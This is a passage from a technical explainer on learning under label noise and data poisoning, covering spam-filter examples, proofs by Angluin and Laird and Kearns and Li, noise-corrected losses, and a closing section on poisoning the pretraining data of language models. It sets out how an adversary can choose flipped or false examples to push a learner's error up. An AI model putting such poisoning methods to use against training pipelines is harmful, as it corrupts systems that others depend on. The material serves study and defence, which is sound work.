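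Random noise would flip every open label. The adversary's sample is the same except that some of those labels are restored. Each restored label gives the correct classifier one fewer disagreement and gives a bad classifier either one more or one fewer. Each restoration therefore leaves the correct classifier's lead unchanged or increases it by two.

If the correct classifier has 200 disagreements and a bad one has 240, and the adversary restores 50 labels, the correct classifier drops to 150 and the bad one can't go below 190. The adversary does the most damage to this learner by flipping every label it can, which is random noise. Diochnos calls the name "malicious" a bit of a paradox, since that version generally leaves fewer wrong labels in the data.

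This result depends on the label errors being random. If a learner sorts messages into groups and gives each group its majority label, a poisoner who can choose which labels to flip needs to flip only slightly more than half of those in groups that make up 5% of the data. Flipping about 2.5% of all labels therefore produces an error of 5%. Diochnos proves a general version, in which flipping a share of labels slightly above e/2 is enough to raise the learner's true error to e. An adversary who can also change the inputs is even more dangerous, even when the examples it can corrupt are picked at random.

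### Conditions for the errors to average out

The argument needs independent label errors, a noise rate below 1/2, enough data and a learner that minimises disagreements.

Label errors average out less reliably when they depend on each other or on the input. If labels flip in batches, for example because an annotator shifts a column in a spreadsheet, the expected values stay the same but chance variation grows. A set of 42,500 messages whose labels flip in batches of 100 has only 425 batches that flip independently. If the errors depend on the input, the expected values change too, and the learner may select the wrong classifier.

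A learner can fail even when the average noise rate is below 1/2. In an example from Angluin and Laird, every input should be labeled positive. One kind of input makes up 10% of the data and has wrong labels 60% of the time, while the other 90% has wrong labels 48% of the time. The average noise rate is 49.2%, and so is the measured error of the correct classifier. A classifier that labels only the rarer kind negative has a measured error of 47.2%. The learner therefore favors this classifier, and becomes more certain of the wrong answer as the data grow. Massart noise excludes this case because its bound applies to every input separately.

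The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the classifier is. A classifier that can memorise every training message and its label, including the flipped labels, has a measured error of zero regardless of its true error.

Even when all of this holds, only the choice of label is safe, since noise can still distort the stated probabilities.

### Why finding the best classifier can be hard

The sample-size bound guarantees that the data contain enough information, but not that a computer can extract it in reasonable time. For example, a filter might mark a message as spam if it contains all of certain words chosen from a list of 100. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such filters, about 10³⁰. At η = 0.2, with the table's target error and chance of failure, 166,000 messages are enough to find a good filter, but no computer could test every filter.

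Angluin and Laird proved that no clever shortcut is likely to exist for finding the filter with the fewest disagreements in every possible data set. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof uses the task of choosing as few junctions as possible in a road network so that every road ends at one of them. They give each junction a word and turn the network into training data:

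- For each junction, there is one spam message that contains every word except that junction's.
- For each road, there are many copies of a legitimate message that lacks the words of the two junctions at its ends.

A filter must classify every legitimate message correctly, because each mistake there counts many times. So it must use a word from at least one end of every road, and each word it uses makes it misclassify one spam message. The filter with the fewest disagreements therefore gives the smallest set of junctions that touches every road.

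For this kind of filter, testing each word separately avoids the problem. If a word belongs to the correct filter, every message without it is legitimate, and noise causes 20% of those messages to be labeled spam when η = 0.2. If instead 30% of the messages without the word are really spam, the share labeled spam is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 38%, by the same identity as before. Angluin and Laird's method drops words for which this share is high and ignores words that nearly every message contains. The resulting filter might not have the fewest disagreements, but its true error is very likely below the target. The method needs 100 tests instead of 10³⁰, and it extends to more complicated rules.

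Uneven noise makes the computation harder but doesn't require more examples. Researchers have had an efficient method for handling random noise in linear classifiers, which include naive Bayes and logistic regression, since the 1990s. In 1988, Sloan asked whether an efficient method existed for Massart noise, even for simple rules of the form "spam if it contains any of these words". More than thirty years later, no known efficient method guaranteed an error below 49% on such rules with just 1% Massart noise.

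Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos found one for all linear classifiers in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019). Their method fits a linear score, keeps its answers only for inputs far from the threshold, and repeats the process on the rest. Its measured error comes arbitrarily close to η, the upper bound on the noise, but this guarantee can be weak. If 1% of the messages have 40% noise and the rest have none, the correct classifier has a measured error of 0.4%, while the guarantee is only about 40%.

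A much better guarantee is probably impossible for any efficient method. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues proved in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) that no efficient method can always get its error below a constant fraction of η, even when the best linear classifier has almost no measured error. The proof assumes that finding hidden numbers from slightly wrong equations, a problem used in cryptography, is as hard as most experts believe.

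It is hard for a computer to minimise the number of disagreements between a classifier and the labels directly, so many methods minimise a smoother penalty instead. Logistic regression, for example, uses a convex penalty, which has no false low points where the search could get stuck. When no input lies too close to the boundary between the classes, a suitable convex penalty works under random noise, because the expected effect of the noise on each label is known in advance. Under Massart noise that effect is not known, and the 2019 paper shows that for any convex penalty there are data on which the resulting linear classifier does hardly better than guessing.

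These are worst-case results, which allow the inputs to follow any distribution. According to the same paper, efficient methods come arbitrarily close to the best linear classifier's measured error when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, even under Massart noise.

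## When do accidental errors still do harm?

Random label errors can leave every decision at a threshold of 0.5 intact and still spoil the probabilities behind those decisions. Suppose a message has a true probability p of being spam, and each training label flips with probability η. The share of such messages with a spam label follows the same formula as measured error, with p in place of the true error. A classifier that fits the noisy labels perfectly therefore learns the probability

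q = η + (1−2η)p

| True probability p | Learned probability q at η = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 |

A filter with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as before. One with a threshold of 0.9 never removes anything, because no output exceeds 0.8. A filter that puts mail scored between 0.2 and 0.9 in an "unsure" folder now puts all mail there.

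This distortion is easy to miss because the classifier is well calibrated to the noisy labels it learned from. About 77% of the messages it scores 0.77 are labeled spam, so testing on held-out data with the same noise won't reveal the problem. Someone has to check a sample of labels carefully to discover that 95% of those messages are actually spam.

If η is known, the formula can run backwards:

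p = (q − η) / (1 − 2η)

Inverting the noise at a rate of η = 0.2 turns a score of 0.77 into 0.57/0.6, or 0.95. Leaving the scores alone and lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.74 works equally well. The inversion also magnifies any error in the score q by 1/(1−2η), so an error of 0.02 grows to 0.03 at η = 0.2 and to 0.10 at η = 0.4. Using the wrong η also distorts the result. If the true rate is 0.2 and someone assumes 0.1, the score of 0.77 becomes 0.84 instead of 0.95. If they assume 0.25, it becomes 1.04, which is impossible for a probability and so at least shows that the assumed rate is too high.

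Naive Bayes can exceed the ceiling of 0.8 because it multiplies the likelihood ratios of individual words instead of fitting the noisy probabilities directly. If two independent words are each ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and the prior odds are even, a message containing both has a 0.99 probability of being spam. A perfect fit to the noisy labels would give 0.79. Flipping 20% of the labels shrinks each word's likelihood ratio from 10 to (0.8 × 10 + 0.2)/(0.2 × 10 + 0.8), or 2.9. With these weaker ratios, naive Bayes still gives a probability of 0.90 for two such words and 0.99 for four.

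### When one kind of mistake is more common

People rarely make both kinds of labeling mistake equally often. Many users delete spam without reporting it, and few report a friend's letter as spam. Call the share of positives with a negative label ρ₊, and the share of negatives with a positive label ρ₋. In this model, class-conditional noise, the learned probability is

q = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)p

If users fail to report 40% of spam and never report legitimate mail, a message with a true spam probability of p has a probability q = 0.6p of being reported as spam. A filter that learns q and blocks messages when q exceeds 0.5 will block only those with p above about 0.83. If 100 messages each have a true probability of 0.8, the filter scores them 0.48 and delivers them all, including about 80 spam messages. More data with the same reporting errors would make the 0.48 estimate more precise without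 moving it closer to 0.8.

Moving the threshold corrects this. A threshold of t on the true probability corresponds to ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)t on the learned probability, so in this example 0.5 becomes 0.3 and 0.9 becomes 0.54. The messages stay in the same order because q always rises with p. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the same model to a classification task in astronomy, concludes that finding the threshold is the only difficulty.

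Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that two common measures can be optimised without knowing the flip rates. One is the AUC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. The other is the balanced error, the average of the two classes' error rates. To minimise the balanced error, the classifier should use the share of positive labels as its threshold. If 40% of the mail is spam and users report 60% of it, 24% of the messages carry a spam label. A threshold of 0.24 on the learned probability corresponds to 0.24/0.6 = 0.4 on the true one, which is the correct threshold for clean data. The two match because the missing reports lower the scores and the threshold by the same factor.

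Menon and colleagues also show that, if the corruption can take any class-dependent form, the balanced error is essentially the only measure that can be minimized without knowing the flip rates. Anyone who wants the fewest mistakes overall, or who needs a filter to act at a true probability of 0.9, has to know something about those rates.

### Correcting the training penalty

Training usually lowers an average penalty, or loss, that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives two ways to change the penalty so that the noise does less harm.

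One method makes the noise cancel on average. Let ℓ(y) be the ordinary penalty for an output when the label is y, let y′ be the other label, and let ρ(y) be the probability that a true label y flips. The corrected penalty for an observed label y is

corrected ℓ(y) = [(1 − ρ(y′)) × ℓ(y) − ρ(y) × ℓ(y′)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

Suppose a filter gives a spam message a 0.9 probability of being spam. Under the logarithmic penalty that logistic regression uses, the penalty is 0.105 if the label is "spam" and 2.303 if it is "legitimate". If 20% of labels flip in each direction, the corrected penalties are −0.627 and 3.035. The message carries the right label 80% of the time, so its average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, the same as with a clean label. However, individual penalties vary far more, so the learner needs more data to estimate the average reliably.

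Natarajan and colleagues' other method multiplies the penalty for positive labels by (1 + ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2 and the penalty for negative labels by (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2. When users miss 40% of spam, these weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Spam labels get more weight because they are always right here, while a "legitimate" label may belong to spam that nobody reported. A message with a true spam probability of 0.5 is labeled spam 30% of the time. The average penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 for delivering it and 0.7 × 0.3 for blocking it. These are equal, as they should be for a message that is equally likely to be spam or legitimate. Engineers already used weighted logistic regression in this way, and Natarajan and colleagues proved in 2013 that it tolerates class-conditional noise.

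On an artificial two-dimensional data set, a support vector machine, which separates classes with as wide a gap as it can, reached 90.8% accuracy with clean labels, 90.6% with 20% of labels flipped and 88.5% with 40% flipped. This was the ordinary method, since equal flip rates make the two weights equal. Small real data sets were harder. On 270 heart-disease records, logistic regression with the corrected penalty reached 83.0% accuracy at 20% noise but only 57.0% at 40%, where always guessing the larger class would give 55.6%. A correction removes the systematic part of the error, but it can't restore the information lost when labels are flipped.

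### Where the flip rates come from

Most corrections require the flip rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this requirement the bottleneck in applying them and proposes a method intended to avoid it. Natarajan and colleagues treated the rates as settings and kept the values that worked best on held-out noisy data. They also found that moderately wrong rates usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

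Menon and colleagues estimate the rates from the classifier's outputs. If some messages are certainly spam and others certainly legitimate, then by the formula for q, the highest learned probability is 1 − ρ₊ and the lowest is ρ₋. Suppose the outputs range from 0.1 to 0.7. Then ρ₋ is 0.1, ρ₊ is 0.3, and the threshold for the fewest mistakes is 0.4. If 34% of the labels are "spam", the true share of spam is (0.34 − 0.1)/(0.7 − 0.1), or 40%. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, independently proposed the same estimates and used them to reweight the training examples.

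The method fails if there are no messages whose true class is certain. A highest output of 0.7 could then mean that 30% of spam lacks a spam label, or that even the most spam-like messages are legitimate three times in ten. The method also needs a flexible classifier. The outputs of a linear logistic regression can come close to 0 and 1 regardless of the noise, so their range can't be used to estimate how many labels were flipped. A single odd input can also set the maximum, so Menon and colleagues suggest using the top and bottom 1% of outputs instead.

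They tested the estimates with a small neural network on several public data sets, including a collection of spam. The table gives the average error on clean test messages over 100 random corruptions of the training labels.

| Positive labels flipped | Negative labels flipped | Error with estimated rates | Error with true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6.52% | 6.52% |
| 10% | 0% | 6.88% | 6.89% |
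| 10% | 20% | 7.51% | 7.48% |
| 20% | 40% | 10.82% | 10.26% |

In the noisiest case, the error rises by 4.3 points, and 3.7 of those points remain even when the learner has the exact rates.

### Mistakes that annotators share

All these corrections assume that a label's chance of flipping depends only on its class. But annotators tend to mislabel the same inputs. Suppose they dislike fundraising appeals and mark 60% of the legitimate ones as spam. If 5% of appeals really are spam, and annotators label all of those correctly, then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6, or 62%, of appeals are labeled spam. More data then only increases the filter's confidence in the wrong answer, as in Angluin and Laird's example of a mislabeled minority.

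Hiring more annotators helps only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. If annotators each mislabel a message with probability 0.2, independently of each other, the majority vote of three is wrong 10% of the time, and that of five is wrong 6% of the time. If they all follow the same misleading instruction, the majority vote repeats the mistake every time. A test set labeled by the same annotators makes this worse, because a filter scores higher when it copies their mistake.

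A learner can't detect such a bias from the noisy data alone. The training set would be the same if 62% of appeals were spam or if only 5% were and annotators mislabeled others because they disliked them. Telling these cases apart takes outside information, such as the recipients' own judgment of a sample.

Noise that depends on the input can also change the order of the scores, even if the flip rate stays below 1/2 on every input. An obvious scam might have p = 0.99 but be written in a language the annotators read badly, so that 30% of such labels flip. Its learned probability is then 0.70. A more doubtful message with p = 0.8, whose labels flip only 5% of the time, gets 0.77. Both are still classified as scams at a threshold of 0.5, but the doubtful message now ranks higher, and no single change of threshold can fix that. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*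 (2016) notes that earlier proofs that suitably flexible classifiers learn the right decisions covered only symmetric and class-conditional noise.

### How harmless-looking noise can defeat a training method

A learner that minimises its disagreements with the training labels can cope with symmetric random label flips, but practical methods usually minimise a convex penalty instead. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that minimising a convex penalty can make a learner fail badly under such noise.

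The theorem concerns boosting, which builds a strong classifier from a weighted vote of weak ones. Several popular versions, including AdaBoost, choose the votes by lowering a convex penalty. The theorem covers smooth convex penalties that never rise as the score for the observed label grows, and that shrink towards zero as the score becomes large. For every such penalty and every noise rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a data set that the method classifies perfectly after training on clean labels but gets half wrong after training on noisy ones.

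The data set has four examples, all labeled positive, and two of them are identical. Each has two features, and the classifier uses their weighted sum. Since the first feature is always positive, a rule that uses only that feature gets every example right. The table shows the results for logistic regression's penalty with a noise rate of 0.2 and suitably small feature values. The average penalty is lowest at weights of about 1.44 and 13.7.

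| Example | Copies | Features | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | (1, 0) | 1.44 |
| "Puller" | 1 | (0.01, 0.05) | 0.70 |
| "Penalizer" | 2 | (0.01, −0.01) | −0.12 |

In Long and Servedio's explanation, the strong example has a negative label one time in five, and the penalty for contradicting that label grows with the first weight. The other examples' features are so small that they would need a first weight of about 139 to reach their ideal score. At that weight, the strong example's wrong labels alone would add about 28 to a total penalty that is otherwise below 3. The learner therefore keeps the first weight small and uses the second one. A large second weight reduces the penalty on the puller by more than it increases the penalty on the two penalizers, so both penalizers end up with a negative score.

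Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements would have avoided this, because the correct rule disagrees with 20% of the noisy labels and the learned one disagrees with 50%. A count treats narrow and huge mistakes alike, whereas minimizing a convex penalty can favor two mistakes with small penalties over one with a large penalty.

The result still holds under either of two common precautions, stopping the booster early (after any fixed number of rounds) or limiting the total size of the weights. However, the data set depends on the penalty and the noise rate, and its critical examples lie very close to the boundary. The theorem shows that no penalty of this type is safe on all data, but it doesn't establish how often real data look like this.

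### Replies to Long and Servedio

One response was to give up convexity. In *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009), Freund compared the penalties that different methods assign when a classifier confidently contradicts a wrong label. AdaBoost's penalty grows exponentially with the size of the contradiction, and the logistic penalty grows roughly linearly. Freund's method uses a non-convex penalty, and it did much better than both on a test problem that Long and Servedio had suggested. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reported further experiments that favoured this approach. Without convexity, however, the search can get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

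Van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) instead kept convexity and let the penalty go below zero. Their "unhinged" loss is 1 − z, where z is the score for the observed label. If labels flip at random with probability η, the average loss is 1 − (1−2η)z, where z is now the score for the true label. The noise only makes the slope gentler, so the best weights of a given total size stay the same. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) built another small data set on which those weights get half the examples wrong, no better than chance, even with clean labels. This happens because raising the score of an example that is already right lowers the loss as much as raising the score of one that is wrong. They add that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data, and that with a linear score it closely resembles a form of naive Bayes.

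The theorem doesn't cover Natarajan and colleagues' corrected penalty either, because that penalty can be negative. Averaged over the label flips, it equals the clean penalty, and the four examples are easy to classify with clean labels. But the correction requires knowing the noise rate and having enough data.

In a later reply, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), Mansour, Nock and Williamson argue that the linear score causes the failure instead. The correct noisy probability is 0.8 for every example in the table, but no pair of weights can produce it for all of them. A decision tree can, because it splits the examples into groups and scores each group separately. Mansour and colleagues devised a booster that lowers convex penalties and works with several kinds of classifier. It fails on Long and Servedio's data when it builds a linear score, but learns the best possible predictions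 when it builds a decision tree, at any noise rate below 1/2. They published a reviewed version in 2023 as *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*.

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Long and Servedio wrote in 2009 that a learner free to choose any function could keep the penalty equally low for all errors, and that boosters built on branching programs tolerate random label flips. The failure requires both a convex penalty and a linear score, so changing either can prevent it. But a more flexible classifier may be able to learn the wrong labels themselves.

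### Memorising the wrong labels

Two 2017 papers on neural networks seemed to conflict. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard set of photographs with random ones. Their networks still learned to reproduce every training label, although this could not help them classify new photographs. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labeled copies of each correctly labeled handwritten digit, and their networks still classified more than 90% of new digits correctly.

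The second result makes sense because the correct label is still the most common one, which is all that a classifier choosing among ten digits needs. A set of 100 random labels includes about ten of each digit, so the correct digit has about 11 labels out of 101 and every other digit has about ten. That lead is tiny, though, and the networks needed more data as the share of correct labels fell.

A network can thus learn the majority label if it has enough examples of each kind of input, and it can memorise individual labels if training continues until it fits them all. A network that learns the noisy frequencies is underconfident, as in the formula at the start. One that has memorised a mislabeled message may instead be overconfident, giving the wrong label a probability near 1 for that message and perhaps for queries that closely resemble it.

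### How much accuracy do random flips cost?

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) measured the effect of random label errors on three older kinds of classifier, including a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. Their label flipping, which they call an attack, was label noise because they picked training images uniformly at random and gave each a randomly chosen wrong label. They also tested backdoors, which are a separate topic. They used one set of images of handwritten digits and one of items of clothing, each with ten classes, 8,000 training images and 2,000 clean test images.

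| Accuracy on clean test images | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| Digits: linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
| Digits: random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
| Clothing: logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Clothing: linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
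| Clothing: random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

The linear classifiers lost 5 to 7 points at 20% noise, and the random forest lost less than one. Even at 20%, the correct label was about 36 times as common as any particular wrong one, so with unlimited data the best decisions would not have changed. A likely reason for the losses is that a linear classifier for these images has 7,850 adjustable numbers, almost as many as there were training images, so it can fit individual mislabeled images. In the forest, many trees vote, so the others can outvote one tree's mistake. The study did not test either explanation.

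Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so small differences in the table mean little. With 2,000 test images, chance alone typically moves an accuracy of 90% by about 0.7 points. The support vector machine even did slightly better on clothing at 20% noise than at 10%.

They did not measure calibration, and it can't be inferred from the accuracy figures. A classifier that matched the labels' true frequencies at 20% noise would never give a digit a probability above 0.8, even if it classified 94% of new digits correctly. A system that sent every digit scored below 0.9 to a person would then send all of them.

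## How much damage can a given share of malicious data do?

Random noise can flip 40% of the labels in a training set and still leave enough information to find the right classifier. An adversary who can replace whole examples, inputs as well as labels, can prevent this by corrupting far fewer examples. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that if such an adversary controls at least e/(1+e) of the examples, no learner can guarantee an error below e for every distribution of inputs. For a target error of 5%, that share is 4.8%.

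The proof uses a noise model that Valiant proposed in 1985. As before, the adversary can corrupt each example with probability η, but it now knows the correct rule, the distribution and everything the learner has done so far. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) classifies this as adversarial noise, in contrast to "benign" noise such as random label flips.

### Two rules that the data cannot separate

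Suppose a filter has to choose between two rules. The first marks a message as spam if it contains "free", and the second requires both "free" and "winner". Suppose also that 95% of messages read "free winner", which both rules mark as spam, and the other 5% read just "free", which only the first rule marks as spam.

The learner receives 1,050 examples. The 1,000 genuine ones are 950 copies of "free winner" and 50 of "free". The adversary has replaced the other 50 with "free" messages that have the wrong label.

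| Message and label | If the first rule is correct | If the second rule is correct |
|---|---|---|
| "free winner", spam | 950 genuine | 950 genuine |
| "free", spam | 50 genuine | 50 false |
| "free", legitimate | 50 false | 50 genuine |

The learner gets the same training set in both cases, so whichever label it chooses for "free" is wrong under one of the rules. That mistake alone gives it an error of 5%. More data would arrive in the same proportions, so neither a larger sample nor a faster computer helps.

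For a general target error e, give the rare message a probability of e. Genuine copies of it then make up (1−η)e of the training data and false copies make up η. These are equal when

η = (1−η)e, which gives η = e/(1+e)

| Target error e | Malicious share at which the guarantee fails |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 0.99% |

The adversary needs exactly e false examples for each genuine one. If e is 0.05, for instance, it needs 50 false examples for 1,000 genuine ones. An adversary that controls a larger share of the data can make the surplus examples genuine.

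This version of the proof follows Diochnos. It requires only two candidate rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, and almost any useful set of rules contains such a pair. Kearns and Li's original proof needs four inputs because their learner can draw positive and negative examples separately. Kearns and Li add that the limit also holds when an adversary may alter a fixed fraction of the finished sample in any way, a setting closer to poisoning.

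A probabilistic classifier can give "free" a score of 0.5, which matches the data, but the system must still deliver or block each message. If it decides by coin toss, its expected error is 2.5% under either rule, so this particular attack fails. The adversary can respond with a distribution in which "free" makes up 10% of messages. The coin toss then has an expected error of 5%, and the adversary needs 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%, of the examples. Tossing coins can therefore raise the limit to 2e/(1+2e) at most.

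Learners that receive examples of only one class are much easier to mislead. One case is learning a filter that marks a message as spam if it contains all of certain words from a list of n. Kearns and Li show that a learner trained on spam alone can't tolerate a malicious share of e/(n−1), where e is the target error rate, if it has to succeed with a probability above 1 − 1/n. With 100 words and a 5% target, this is about 0.05%, or one example in 2,000. The adversary can choose a distribution that divides the 5% among 99 rare kinds of spam, and then insert one kind of legitimate message, labelled as spam, about as often as each of those. Without any legitimate examples, the learner can't tell which of the 100 kinds is legitimate.

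### The limit is a worst case over distributions

In the proof, the adversary can add just enough false copies of the rare message to cancel out the genuine ones. If "free" made up 20% of messages, there would be 200 genuine copies and only 50 false ones, so the learner would choose the right label. If it made up 1%, ten false copies would be enough, but the mistake would affect only 1% of messages. In this setup, an adversary limited to a fixed number of false copies does the most damage when the message has the same number of genuine copies.

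The probability drops well before the label changes. Suppose the first rule is correct, so "free" really is spam. With 50 genuine copies and 40 false ones, a learner that matches the frequencies gives "free" a 0.56 probability of being spam, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 still blocks it. At a threshold of 0.9, it takes only six false copies to stop the filter from blocking it.

With enough data, a learner that picks whichever classifier disagrees with the fewest examples comes close to the limit. Suppose someone adds 50 false examples to 1,000 genuine ones. At worst, the best classifier disagrees with all 50 and a worse one agrees with them all. The learner can then pick the worse one only if it makes at most 50 more mistakes on the genuine examples. The false examples can therefore raise the error rate on the genuine ones by at most 5 percentage points, however extreme they are.

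Kearns and Li give a simpler guarantee when one of the candidate classifiers is correct and the malicious share is below e/4. The correct classifier disagrees with less than e/4 of the examples on average. A classifier with a true error of e or more disagrees with more than 3e/4 of them on average, even if it agrees with every example the adversary supplies. Any classifier that disagrees with less than e/2 of a large enough sample is therefore very likely to have a true error below e. The required sample size grows only in proportion to 1/e and the logarithm of the number of candidates.

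The learner needs more data as the malicious share approaches the limit, e/(1+e). Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues show in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* that the learner needs at least about e/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the distance between the malicious share and the limit, and d is the VC dimension. Reducing Δ by a factor of ten multiplies the first term by 100 and the second by ten.

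Getting close to the limit may also be computationally hard. For filters that require several words, Kearns and Li prove that any efficient method that gets close to the limit, and produces filters of the same form, would also improve on the best known approximation for the set cover problem. The goal in that problem is to find the smallest collection of sets that together contain every item. Their own efficient method tolerates a share of malicious data that is roughly inversely proportional to the number of words in the correct rule.

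None of this sets an upper limit on the damage to classifiers trained in practice, because most training methods minimise a penalty that can give one example far more influence than a single vote.

### Why small shares often do little

For many such methods, a small share of poison does very little damage to the average loss. Let θ₀ be the weights that minimise the loss on clean data. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, the learner minimises

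(1−ε) × clean loss + ε × poison loss

At θ₀, the clean loss is at the bottom of a valley, so its slope is zero and only the poison pulls on the weights. Call the slope of the poison loss at this point g. As the weights move away from θ₀, the clean loss starts to pull them back, with a force that depends on its curvature H. The two forces balance when the weights have moved by about

−εH⁻¹g

A single weight shifts in the direction that lowers the poison loss, by the poison share times the slope of the poison loss, divided by the curvature of the clean loss. With many weights, the curvature H is a matrix and multiplying by its inverse H⁻¹ replaces the division, so a slope of the same size moves the weights furthest in the directions where the clean loss is flattest.

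The damage is proportional to ε², although the shift is proportional to ε, because loss near its minimum rises with the square of the distance from that minimum. Halving the shift therefore cuts the damage to a quarter.

Suppose a filter uses logistic regression to learn a single number, the log-odds that a message containing "prize" is spam. In the clean data, 90% of these messages are spam. A poisoner adds more messages that contain the word and labels them all legitimate. Here g is 0.9 and H is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the formula predicts a shift of −10ε.

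| Poison share of "prize" messages | Learned probability | Predicted shift in log-odds | Actual shift | Rise in average clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.896 | −0.05 | −0.049 | 0.00011 |
| 1% | 0.891 | −0.10 | −0.096 | 0.00043 |
| 2% | 0.882 | −0.20 | −0.186 | 0.0016 |
| 10% | 0.810 | −1.00 | −0.747 | 0.031 |

Between 0.5% and 2%, each doubling of the malicious share nearly quadruples the increase in loss. At 10%, the formula is no longer accurate because it describes only small shifts.

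These are shares of the messages that contain "prize", not of all messages. A rare word's weight is easy to change, as with "invoice" in the small filter, because the word adds little curvature to the overall loss.

### When the square law fails

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, prove the formula and the square law under these conditions:

- The clean and poison losses are smooth enough near θ₀ to have a power series.
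- The clean loss curves upwards in every direction from θ₀.
- The loss used to evaluate the classifier also has its minimum at θ₀ and curves upwards from there.
- The poison stays the same as its share changes.

The result describes the minimum of the average loss, so it also assumes that the learner has plenty of data and trains until it reaches that minimum.

If the evaluation data differ from the clean training data, or training stops early, the clean model may not minimize the evaluation loss. A small shift in the weights then changes that loss in proportion to ε. If the clean loss is almost flat in some direction, the poison can move the weights very far in that direction. An adversary may also make the poison more extreme as its share shrinks. For example, one point at a distance of 1,000 pulls an ordinary average as hard as 100 points at a distance of 10.

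The square law describes the average loss, not the number of wrong decisions. In the two-rule example with a threshold of 0.5, 40 false copies cause no mistakes, but 51 can make the filter wrong on 5% of messages.

### What happened in language models

Halder and colleagues began with experiments in which the damage did not follow the square law. They pre-trained language models similar to the open OLMo family on data in which they had corrupted a controlled fraction of the tokens. For each fraction, they trained a poisoned model and a clean one with the same architecture, number of tokens and training schedule, then compared the two on the same clean text.

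The damage, Δ, is the relative rise in perplexity, which is e raised to the average logarithmic loss per token. If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one has 21, Δ is 5%. The poison was not meant to produce any particular behaviour, and it made up a larger share of the data than in studies of backdoors.

The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The fitted exponent a was not a whole number, and it drifted during training, as the paper shows for a model with 774 million parameters. When Halder and colleagues compared models of different sizes at corresponding points in training, larger models had higher values of both a and C. A higher C means more damage at large shares, but a higher a means that damage falls faster as the share shrinks, so these results don't show that larger models are more fragile or more robust overall.

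Removing half of the poison leaves 25% of the damage if the exponent a is 2, 35% if a is 1.5, and 50% if a is 1.

A smooth loss with a well-defined minimum would give an exponent of 2, or another whole number in special cases, so at least one of these conditions must fail. Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because training is unfinished and the loss is nearly flat in many directions. In a direction with curvature λ, training for a time T completes a fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of the learning. At T = 10, the model has learned almost everything in a direction with curvature 1, but only about 10% in a direction with curvature 0.01.

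Two things then change as training continues. The clean signal that the model has not yet learned shrinks in proportion to T^(−β), while the influence of the poison grows in proportion to T^γ, because it gradually reaches flatter directions. Leaving out constants, the damage includes two terms:

ε × T^(−β) × T^γ + ε² × T^(2γ)

The first term exists because the clean model has not reached its minimum, so even a small shift affects the loss. The second is the usual squared term. They are equal when T is about ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and at that point both are proportional to

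ε^(2β/(β+γ))

Halder and colleagues argue that β is larger than γ, which puts the exponent between 1 and 2. If β were twice γ, the exponent would be 4/3, and halving the share of malicious data would leave about 40% of the damage.

The paper proposes this mechanism for the larger models, where the exponent starts near 1 early in training and rises. In the smaller models, it starts at 1 and falls towards zero. The paper attributes this to a larger mismatch between training and test data.

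The evidence for the flat directions comes from one model with about 168 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens. Its curvatures had a "heavy tail" of nearly flat directions with an exponent of about 0.33, which means that lowering the curvature cutoff by a factor of eight only halves the number of directions below it. This supports one part of the explanation. The rest assumes that training happened to last about as long as the two terms take to become equal, and Halder and colleagues leave the connection between their theory and real language models as an open question.

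The fitted law is also unreliable for very small shares. For a fixed training time, the second term shrinks faster than the first as ε falls, so the damage should eventually become proportional to ε. The paper warns that the law may not extend to arbitrarily small shares and that this range needs more experiments.

### Concentrated and diluted poison

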